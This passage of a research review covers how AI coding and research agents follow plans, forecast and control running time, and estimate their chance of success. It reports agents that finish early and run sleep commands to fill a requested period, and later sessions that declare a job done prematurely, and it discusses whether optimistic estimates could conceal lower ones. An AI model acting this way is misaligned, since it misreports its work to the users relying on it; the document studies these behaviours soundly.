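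Adding sensible phases to the plan didn't help much either. One version had the agent run the project's existing tests at the start and the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did something similar and changed little, but DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because pages of early test output distracted it from finding the fault. Asking for a summary at the end made almost no difference, except that DeepSeek-R1's tool calls broke down again. When the plan called for writing the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first.

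The simplest and most useful change was to have the harness put the standard plan back into the context every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs. Compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders can't have worked just by making agents complete more phases in order. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. The compliance scores would not reflect much of that benefit, because reading any file counts as navigation.

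Other work also suggests that a plan has to stay in the model's context for the agent to follow it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that intervenes when a run goes off course. By the same compliance measures, agents using LivePlan skipped fewer phases and kept closer to the planned order. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its plan at nearly every step once the experimenters removed the store that held its commitments. An agent could also abandon its plan if compaction removes it from the context. The agent in the experiment never completed a task, so the result is not evidence about task success.

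Reminders should also help with self-set plans, which compete with accumulating tool results for the model's attention just as supplied plans do. Unfamiliar phases will probably do less harm, because a model is likely to write a plan that suits its habits. For the same reason, compliance with a self-set plan is weaker evidence that the plan guided the agent. An agent that would have navigated, patched and tested anyway can write down those three steps and follow them perfectly. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal but advise against training agents to maximize it, because some departures from a plan are improvements.

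### Stronger models on longer jobs

Both studies used small or older models, and Oota and colleagues set a limit of 24 steps in the environment. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested more capable models on tasks that require choosing among a large number of tools. In about 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the model made some progress, then left every route that could have led to a solution and did not return to one. However, the benchmark compares runs with known solutions, not with the agent's own plan, so an agent that faithfully followed a bad plan would look the same as one that abandoned a good plan.

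*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested the frontier models GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by having each build 3D browser games from an empty folder. A lead agent first wrote a blueprint covering the game's mechanics, controls and 3D models, and a second agent then built and playtested the game. Depending on the model, the median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and roughly 700 to 1,100 tool calls. Bai and colleagues conclude from the development logs that the agents rarely lost track of the goal.

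This finding doesn't settle whether the frontier models followed their blueprints, because an agent can keep its goal in view and still abandon its plan. The harness also gave the agents detailed instructions for planning, delegating and testing in a browser, so the result isn't due to the models alone. Keeping the goal in view did not ensure a finished game either. The best of the four configurations averaged 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game did what the specification required.

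## Deadlines: how well agents predict and control their own running time

An agent's plan often includes times for its subgoals, such as the "one hour" for updating the callers in the payments example. To set such a time and keep to it, an agent has to forecast how long the work will take, control how long it works, and judge how much time it has already spent. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested these abilities separately and found that an agent can be good at one and poor at another. GPT-6 Astra typically came within a factor of 1.2 of the running time a user requested, but its forecasts of its own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

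### Why a model has no clock

A language model works from the text in its context, and that text doesn't show how long the model took to write it. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's servers and 20 on a consumer graphics card. The text doesn't show which of these the model is running on. The model can estimate from its training data roughly how long tasks take people, and the harness may give it the current time.

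An agent can also track time by running a command that prints the time, comparing the timestamps on files it has created, or reading the durations that test programs print when they finish. But it learns the time only when it checks. In one AgentTime run, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, which it did to pace itself, and answered after fifteen minutes.

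### Working for a requested time

AgentTime consists of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, computer use and AI research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told agents to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did each task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next. Requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, but only four tasks had any above 8.3 hours.

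The agents received the requested time as an instruction, but the harness didn't enforce it. A hidden limit ended a run only at twice the longest time requested for that task. A timer outside the agent's reach measured each run, and every agent could check a clock. Fable ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, while Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in Codex.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
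|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Runs that ended too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Runs that ended too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical miss, as a factor | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The last row compares runs of the same task, where running time grew roughly as the requested time raised to a power b. An agent that followed every request exactly would have a b of 1. The fitted values were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. Requesting 16 times as much time therefore lengthened Fable's runs by a factor of 16^0.24, or about 1.9.

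Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time affected it more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

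Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on short requests. The 5% margin on a 75-second request is less than four seconds, and a single agent step can take longer. The instruction also asked for the "full" period, so running slightly over arguably follows it better than stopping slightly early. If every run that lasted at least 95% of the requested time counts as a success, Astra met 97% of requests, Sol 87% and Fable 45%.

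Because the models ran in different harnesses, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks. Fable was on time in 5 of 98 runs in Claude Code and 1 of 98 in Codex. Astra was on time in 60 of 98 runs in Codex and 26 of 98 in Claude Code. The harness therefore matters, but Astra followed requests far more closely than Fable in both. Changing the model shifted b by about 0.7, and changing the harness shifted it by about 0.15. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's decline in Claude Code. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's question runs through that provider in its usual harness, Codex, 7 were on time, compared with 12 originally.

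### Meeting a deadline without using the time

An agent can stop working long before it ends a run, even if the run ends exactly on time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed transcripts to see how agents spent their time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then used a sleep command to wait until the requested time was nearly up.

Those 14 runs are 9% of the 158 reviewed, but the 158 include closed-book questions. All 14 were among Astra's 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks, or 29% of them. In another 24, Astra spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work. It was still working in only 11, by the reviewers' definition that either the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs. Fable was still working in all of its on-time agentic runs, but there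 were only four.

A timer would record the sleeping runs as successes. A user who saw only the start and end times would conclude that the agent had been working the whole time, and might allow as much time for the next task. The transcript shows the sleep command, so this kind of waiting is easy to detect. Rechecking is harder to judge because it may find a real mistake or may only fill the time. On one science question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

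Sleeping disobeys the instruction to work for the full period, but it needn't be an attempt to deceive, because an agent that has run out of useful work must stop early, wait, or find something else to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't treat stopping early or sleeping as evidence that an agent is evading a monitor. They leave open whether agents tell users when they have finished early or waited.

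Longer runs also usually didn't produce better results. Astra ran about 12 times longer when asked for a task's longest running time than when asked for its shortest, but it scored the same on 64% of tasks and higher on only 23%. That leaves about 13% where it scored lower, which suggests that some of the improvements were chance differences between runs. Extra time did help on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

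### Forecasts of running time

Users can ask an agent to forecast its token use or chance of success, but while waiting for a result, they mainly want to know when it will arrive. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes it would need for each of the 222 tasks. The agent then did the task in a separate session, without being told how long to take.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
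|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average overestimate, as a factor | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss in either direction, as a factor | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Sol's forecasts missed by more than the other two models' because it consistently overestimated. Dividing its forecasts by three would probably make them about as accurate as the others, which miss by a factor of nearly three. The remaining error varies from task to task, so no fixed correction would remove it.

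A forecast that is right on average may also contain little information about the task. In a preliminary study, two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast around an hour and a half for most programming tasks, however long the tasks took. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs averaged 85 minutes, whereas GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. The newer models' forecasts do increase roughly in proportion to the running time.

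These results measure the time until the agent ended its session, whether or not it had solved the task, so they are a limited guide to when work will be finished. The three agents averaged only 55% to 62% of the available score in the runs with requested durations, so many of the runs without requested durations probably also ended with wrong or unfinished work.

Garikaparthi found larger overestimates in older models on 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Both models gave somewhat longer forecasts for longer tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open-weight models showed no significant correlation. On six multi-step tasks that took GPT-5 about a minute each, its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times too long.

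GPT-5's median overestimate of its running time fell from 7.8 times at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to longer runs, which brought the actual times closer to the forecasts. Telling the model about one of its earlier errors seemed to help more. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the tasks before and after the feedback were different, and individual forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four.

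Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take them longer. Random pairs were easy because the durations differed so much. On 26 pairs chosen to be hard, the four models were right between 46% and 58% of the time, which is close to chance. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task appears.

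That explanation is plausible, but 11 pairs are weak evidence for it. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed independently, at least one would score that low about 12% of the time. Some pairs also differed by less than a second, such as two tasks that took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds. Failing to order those is weak evidence about whether an agent can plan an evening's work.

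### Judging afterwards how long a run took

Without a clock or timestamps, models are poor at estimating how long a task took, even after finishing it. Garikaparthi reports that GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds on average for responses that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 for responses that took 19. On four multi-step tasks that ran for about ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated roughly 30 seconds or less.

Newer agents do much better when their transcripts contain time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With the transcript in view, Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the true time. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short science questions. Without them, the three models were off by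 factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' own reasoning, so the missing time cues may not account for the whole effect.

Agents therefore seem to infer elapsed time from evidence in the transcript. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in the transcript correlated with running time slightly better than the agents' own estimates did (0.91 versus 0.86 in Claude Code, and 0.52 versus 0.48 in Codex). An agent that continues from a compacted summary could lose track of time if the summary omits the timestamps. The harness can avoid this problem by measuring the time itself.

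### The planning fallacy in people

People usually make the opposite error and underestimate how long their own work will take. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had called most likely, and only 49% by their worst-case date. A later paper, *Backward planning*, cites similar underestimates for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

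In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they made predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, and only 7% were about their past experience. The bias disappeared in a further experiment when students had to connect relevant experiences with their predictions.

Agents in AgentTime overestimated their running time, the reverse of the planning fallacy, but this doesn't show that they also overestimate how long it takes to get a task done. The students were timed until they handed in their theses, whereas an agent was timed only until it decided to end the run. The students also had other courses and obligations, while an agent usually works without interruption.

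Students were much better at meeting deadlines set by others than at finishing by the time they had predicted. Those whose assignments had an external deadline expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, with 12.9 days available. About 81% met the deadline, while 39% finished by their predicted time. Their actual completion times correlated strongly with the deadline (0.82), but their predictions correlated with it only weakly (0.23).

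### Showing agents what they have left

A deadline is more useful to an agent that can see how much time remains. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had agents negotiate for four to six minutes. Some learned the total time at the start, and others also saw the remaining time at every turn. The agents that saw the remaining time did better, which suggests that the others had trouble keeping track of it.

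*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with tool calls instead of time. Its web research agents could make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 searches and one or two page visits before stopping, and answered 12.6% of questions correctly. The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which appends the number of calls used and remaining to every tool result, and accuracy rose to 14.6%. With the tracker and a limit of ten calls per tool, accuracy was still 12.8%, at about two thirds of the original cost.

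The gain was much larger for coding agents with a tight limit. With a limit of 50 tool calls per task on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of bugs without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using almost the same number of calls. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, and its success rate rose to 63.0% when the limit was raised to 70. Many of its runs had probably reached the 50-call limit before it submitted a fix, so the tracker may have helped mainly by prompting it to finish. With 70 calls, the tracker raised the success rate from 63.0% to 70.0%.

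The count alone may not explain these gains, because the tracker also comes with instructions on how to use a large, medium or small remaining budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on web research further, to 24.6%, with a system that also plans, verifies each proposed answer and uses leftover calls for new attempts. Most of that improvement therefore came with extra checks and retries. Being able to check the remaining budget isn't always enough either. In AgentTime, Fable could check a clock at any time but still missed most requests.

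### What a self-set deadline tells a user

None of these experiments required an agent to set its own deadline and keep it. The closest is the preliminary AgentTime study, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to write down a forecast of their running time before starting work. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5, so it evidently didn't feel bound to use all the time it had forecast.

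For the payments service, "one hour" is therefore a rough guess at when the agent will stop. If the forecast were off by Astra's typical factor of 2.9, the agent would stop after about 20 minutes or about three hours, and many runs would miss by more. The agent is more likely to stop early than late, but stopping early would not mean that all twelve callers were ready.

Asking the agent to work for the full hour would make its stopping time more predictable, at least with Astra, but less informative about its progress, since the agent might finish early and sleep, or reach the hour with three callers left. A user who needs to know when the callers will be ready would do better to look at how long similar jobs took. Garikaparthi likewise advises developers to log actual durations and rely on external timers. When the hour is up, the user will still learn more from searching the twelve programs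 for the old library's name than from the time elapsed.

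## Whether estimates of success become more accurate as a run goes on

In experiments, an agent's estimates of its chance of success often become only a little more accurate during a run, and sometimes they become less accurate, even though the agent has more evidence by then, such as the code, the failed tests and its own mistakes. The clearest improvement comes on research questions, and only when the agent is about to submit its answer.

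### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is whether successes get higher estimates than failures.

Suppose a company has ten services like the payments service, and agents manage to move four of them. Here are the estimates that two agents might have given:

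| | Estimate for each of the 4 successes | Estimate for each of the 6 failures | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 84% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the company decide which services to inspect. Agent B overestimates its success by 44 points, but its estimates do separate the successes from the failures. Agent B's fault is also easier to correct, because once the company has a record of past runs, it can read "80%" as a warning. No record would make Agent A's estimates informative.

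To measure calibration error, researchers commonly group similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Agent A's error is 0 and Agent B's is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and Agent B's is 1.

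### Estimating the remaining work at every turn

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how much work they had left. They recorded an agent doing a task without a budget, then replayed the run one turn at a time. At each turn they gave the same model the transcript so far, a total budget and the amount already used. The model had to give a range for how much more the task would use, or answer "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, answering them used none of the run's tokens and could not change what the agent did.

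The experiment tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) on four kinds of task. Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Search-R1 (questions that take several searches to answer) and SWE-bench (software bugs) had budgets in tokens. Warehouse, a simulated electronics business, had a budget of weeks, storage space and money.

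If a run succeeds and R is the amount it really still needed, a range from L to H earns

score = 1 − (H − L) / R

as long as R lies inside the range and the result is not negative. Otherwise the score is 0. With 1,000 tokens truly left, a range of 800–1,200 earns 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. A range of 300–700 is just as narrow but earns 0 because it misses. A range of 400–1,600 also earns 0, since it is wider than the quantity it estimates. So does "impossible".

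Most ranges missed the actual value. The highest hit rate was 50%, for Gemini on Warehouse, and on SWE-bench the hit rates ran from 6.5% for Qwen3 to 44.3% for GPT-5.2. The hit rates are easier to interpret than the average scores Lin and colleagues also report. Under the scoring formula, an average can't exceed the hit rate, but Gemini's average on Sokoban is 0.313 with a hit rate of 8.8%, so the averages must include something else.

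In all twenty combinations of model and task, the estimates leaned towards optimism, with more ranges too low than too high. Within a kind of task, the weaker models were more optimistic. Models that did a task well did not reliably estimate it well. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they attach that figure to different pairs of measures in different places. In their results table, success rates and hit rates correlate at about 0.44.

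Later estimates were more accurate on some tasks. Lin and colleagues scored the models' verdicts on whether a run could still succeed out of 100, giving equal weight to recognizing feasible and impossible cases. The score over all turns was higher than the score on the first turn alone in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, including all five on Warehouse. It was 21.9 points higher for Gemini on Sokoban but 12.5 points lower for Qwen3 on SWE-bench.

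Even so, models detected failure late. In failed runs, more than 70% of their verdicts were still "feasible" after the run had used 60% of its budget. The share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little of the budget.

### Stopping a run when the model says "impossible"

Lin and colleagues used the recorded runs to work out what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings don't include the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every turn.

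The 64% savings come largely from Warehouse, which helps explain how they can be so high when models recognize failure late. GPT-5.2, which had the highest overall figure, saved 91% on Warehouse, compared with 31% on Sokoban, 20% on SWE-bench and nothing on Search-R1. Warehouse also accounts for 545 of the 562 "impossible" verdicts on runs that would have succeeded. Its runs had no natural point of success or failure, so the researchers afterwards assigned each one a cash target and budgets that would make half the runs fail. The combined savings therefore depend on an artificial mix of successful and failed runs.

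The SWE-bench results are more relevant to coding agents. No model gave up on a successful run in the sample of 512 estimates per model, and the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen3 to 51% for Gemini. But the verdict "impossible" appeared in only 44 of the 125 failed runs. On tasks like these, the verdict seems to be a good reason to stop, but its absence is only weak evidence that the run will succeed.

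### Confidence during coding tasks

A verdict of "feasible" could mean a 55% or a 95% chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for a probability instead. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per bug. The models estimated their chance of eventual success after every tool call, and once more after submitting an answer.

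The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the tasks. All ten models were optimistic, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less so. The Claude Sonnet models became more optimistic as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on bugs they went on to fix, which at first improved discrimination (how well the estimates separated successes from failures). Their confidence then rose slowly on bugs they failed to fix, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several of them did better after submitting an answer and reflecting on it. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call, and models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

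Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence moved the other way during the run. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that typically requires changes to several files. A second copy of the model made its first estimate before the work started, when it could read the task and the code but not run anything. It then judged the unfinished run at three points and, at the end, the finished patch.

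GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% three quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, and its average fell from 58% to 17%. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". Calibration improved for GPT as its average came closer to its true success rate, but the estimates fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so the decline didn't help to identify the failures. Once the estimator saw the finished patch, the average jumped to 73% for GPT and 61% for Claude.

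The table gives the AUROC at each point, where 0.5 is chance.

| When the model made the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the work, when asked to look for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

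All three models' estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a neat patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's discrimination score runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

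The two studies may have found opposite trends because they differed in who made the estimate and how the researchers asked for it. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent judged itself after each step. Kaddour and colleagues gave the transcript to a fresh copy of the agent and asked it to consider, among other things, whether the agent seemed confused. Neither study isolated the effect of these differences, and the two studies also used different models and tasks. A rise or fall in confidence during a run is therefore weak evidence that the run is going well or badly.

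### Confidence during web research

Estimates are more informative on research questions, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions with a search engine and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 after 90% of it, then rose to 0.85 at the final step. Measures based on token probabilities did worse throughout, and combining them with stated confidence didn't help.

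Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, agents explicitly abandoned a line of search in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 such changes per run. In one successful run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right man. The early confidence estimates were for searches that the agent later gave up. The correlation between confidence and success was almost zero just before an agent's last change of direction, and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

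This fits the results from BAGEN, where stopping early saved four of the five models almost nothing on search questions. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening during the run.

The final estimates were much more informative here than in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks. A research agent can compare its answer with each clue in the question, but a coding agent often doesn't know what the tests will check. A patch can also look right while breaking code that the agent never opened.

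### Asking for faults

For the last row of the table, Kaddour and colleagues told the estimator to find problems with the patch and then estimate its chance of being right, instead of asking whether it was correct. One failed patch for an online library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer called it complete and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for faults found that another function would still drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

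Asking the models to look for faults lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Part of this improvement is trivial, because any instruction that lowers all estimates will improve calibration when the estimates are too high. This seems to explain all of GPT's improvement, since its estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Adjusting GPT's ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to past outcomes lowered the error to 0.01, without any search for faults.

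For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones (16 points versus 8 for Claude, 18 versus 5 for Gemini). This suggests that the reviewers found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. The search roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. It may still be worth the money, because a user can check a named fault in the code but has no way to check a lower percentage.

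### Training models to estimate better

Training improves yes-or-no verdicts more easily than ranges. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on Sokoban positions, half of which it could still solve within the budget. Its verdicts on whether it could do so were right 25.5% of the time before training, which is worse than guessing, and about 90% afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and mostly needed to learn the form of the answer. Its ranges contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards.

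Other versions of the model reached hit rates of around 90% or more, but only by giving ranges up to 2,000 tokens wide on a task with a budget of 2,500. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing examples of them, failed on its own, and the model answered "impossible" every time. Models trained on one kind of task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

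In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the same small model to state its confidence at each step of the ALFWorld household chores. The reward depended on whether the whole run later succeeded:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under this rule, the best policy is to state the true probability. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it says 30%, and 0.54 if it says 80%.

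Hathidara also tested a rule that estimates success from the step number alone, with a lower estimate for each later step. Over all steps, this rule had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence. The rule works because failed runs last longer, so most late steps belong to failures. An agent whose confidence simply fell with time would therefore appear to foresee its own failure. In the first three steps, the rule is no better than chance, while the untrained agent scored 0.689 and the trained versions scored between 0.737 and 0.790. Training therefore taught them something about their likelihood of success.

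The trained agents mainly learned to recognize tasks they were likely to fail. When an agent tried the same task several times, training did not make it measurably better at telling which attempts would succeed. Its confidence could help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding whether a particular run had gone wrong. In a second text game, TextWorld, training did make the agent better at telling which attempts would succeed over the first few steps. Hathidara could not determine whether this came from the reward for accurate confidence or from the model stating its confidence in the right format more often.

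The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement in calibration comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Agent A in the example above could have reached a perfect score the same way.

### Underestimated tokens, overestimated minutes

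Models in BAGEN usually underestimated the tokens they still needed, while most forecasts of running time in AgentTime were too long. The same model can make both errors if it underestimates how fast it works. Suppose an agent expects to write 30,000 tokens at 20 tokens a second, which would take 25 minutes. If it actually writes 60,000 tokens at 100 a second, it uses twice as many tokens as expected but finishes in 10 minutes.

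Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention that agents might base their time estimates on assumptions about speed, but their experiments didn't test this. In their preliminary study, two models estimated that a skilled professional would need three to four times as long as the models would, so agents don't simply quote human durations.

The experiments also differed in design. AgentTime timed agents until they stopped, whether or not they had finished, so stopping early could make a forecast look too long. In BAGEN, the prompt stated a budget, and models were supposed to say "impossible" if they thought the task would exceed it. Any range within the budget is too low for a run that goes over it. This can't be the whole explanation, because ranges were also too low on Warehouse, where the researchers set the budgets of half the runs at or above what those runs had used.

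BAGEN also used earlier models with little or no reasoning before they answered, while AgentTime used newer ones at their highest reasoning effort. No experiment has yet compared forecasts of tokens and minutes for the same runs. Until one does, a correction based on past runs should be specific to the model and the unit. Someone who learned from AgentTime to shorten an agent's time estimates would make its token estimates less accurate by shortening them too.

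### What an optimistic estimate reveals about the agent

All of these studies compare a model's stated estimates with what happened, which can't distinguish a sincere mistake from deliberate exaggeration. If an agent estimates an 80% chance of success and succeeds 30% of the time, its estimates are too high, but this doesn't show that it concealed a lower estimate.

Barkan and colleagues have some evidence that the estimates are sincere. In a separate experiment, they offered models nine small programming contracts, one after another. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose them so that each model could complete about half. A model with more accurate estimates than the ones it stated could have avoided losses by declining the contracts it was likely to fail. Instead, the models' choices were roughly those of a rational, somewhat risk-averse agent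 acting on the stated estimates. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made a profit of about zero. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. However, the money was imaginary and the tasks took a single step, so agents might behave differently on long jobs where reporting likely failure has consequences.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether a run will succeed. Predictors that used the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text, did best in all nine combinations of model and task, ahead of predictors based on its output probabilities. Researchers fit such predictors to known outcomes, so the predictors can pick up patterns that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. Their accuracy therefore doesn't establish that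 the model is concealing a lower estimate. It would be stronger evidence of concealment if an agent reasoned that a run would probably fail and then told the user it would probably succeed.

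## Whether committing to checkpoints in advance improves reliability

Committing to checkpoints in advance probably makes an agent more reliable on work near the limit of what its model can do, but adds cost for little benefit on easier work. The evidence comes mainly from two engineering reports by Anthropic, each about a handful of runs. The argument for committed checkpoints has four premises:

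1. The condition tracks the real goal.
2. The agent cannot loosen the condition later.
3. Someone other than the agent judges whether the work meets it.
4. Failing it has a consequence.

In the payments example, an agent that had finished only nine callers could not then move on to the tests. A search would find the old library still in three programs, something outside the agent would read the result, and the harness would send the agent back to work. If the agent read the result itself, it might dismiss the three matches as unimportant.

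A check followed by a retry can raise the chance of success even if nobody wrote down the check's condition beforehand. Committing to the condition in advance could also let the agent work toward it and prevent anyone from adjusting it to suit work already done.

### The feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents building a web application from a short brief, such as a clone of the company's chat site. The job was too big for one context window, so it ran over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the ones before. Even with Claude Opus 4.5, two failures recurred. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened and spend a long time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see that earlier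 sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

In the first session, the engineers used an initializer, an agent specially prompted to prepare the project for later sessions. It wrote a script for setting up the environment, a progress log and a list of features. The list for the chat site had more than 200 entries, each marked as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, gave five steps, including clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appeared in the sidebar. Each later session worked on one feature and had to leave the code tidy, documented and free of major bugs.

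Working on one feature at a time made a session less likely to end with the application half built. The list also let a new session check progress instead of relying on a general impression. It could see, for example, that 80 features were still marked as failing and so the job wasn't done.

### The sprint contract

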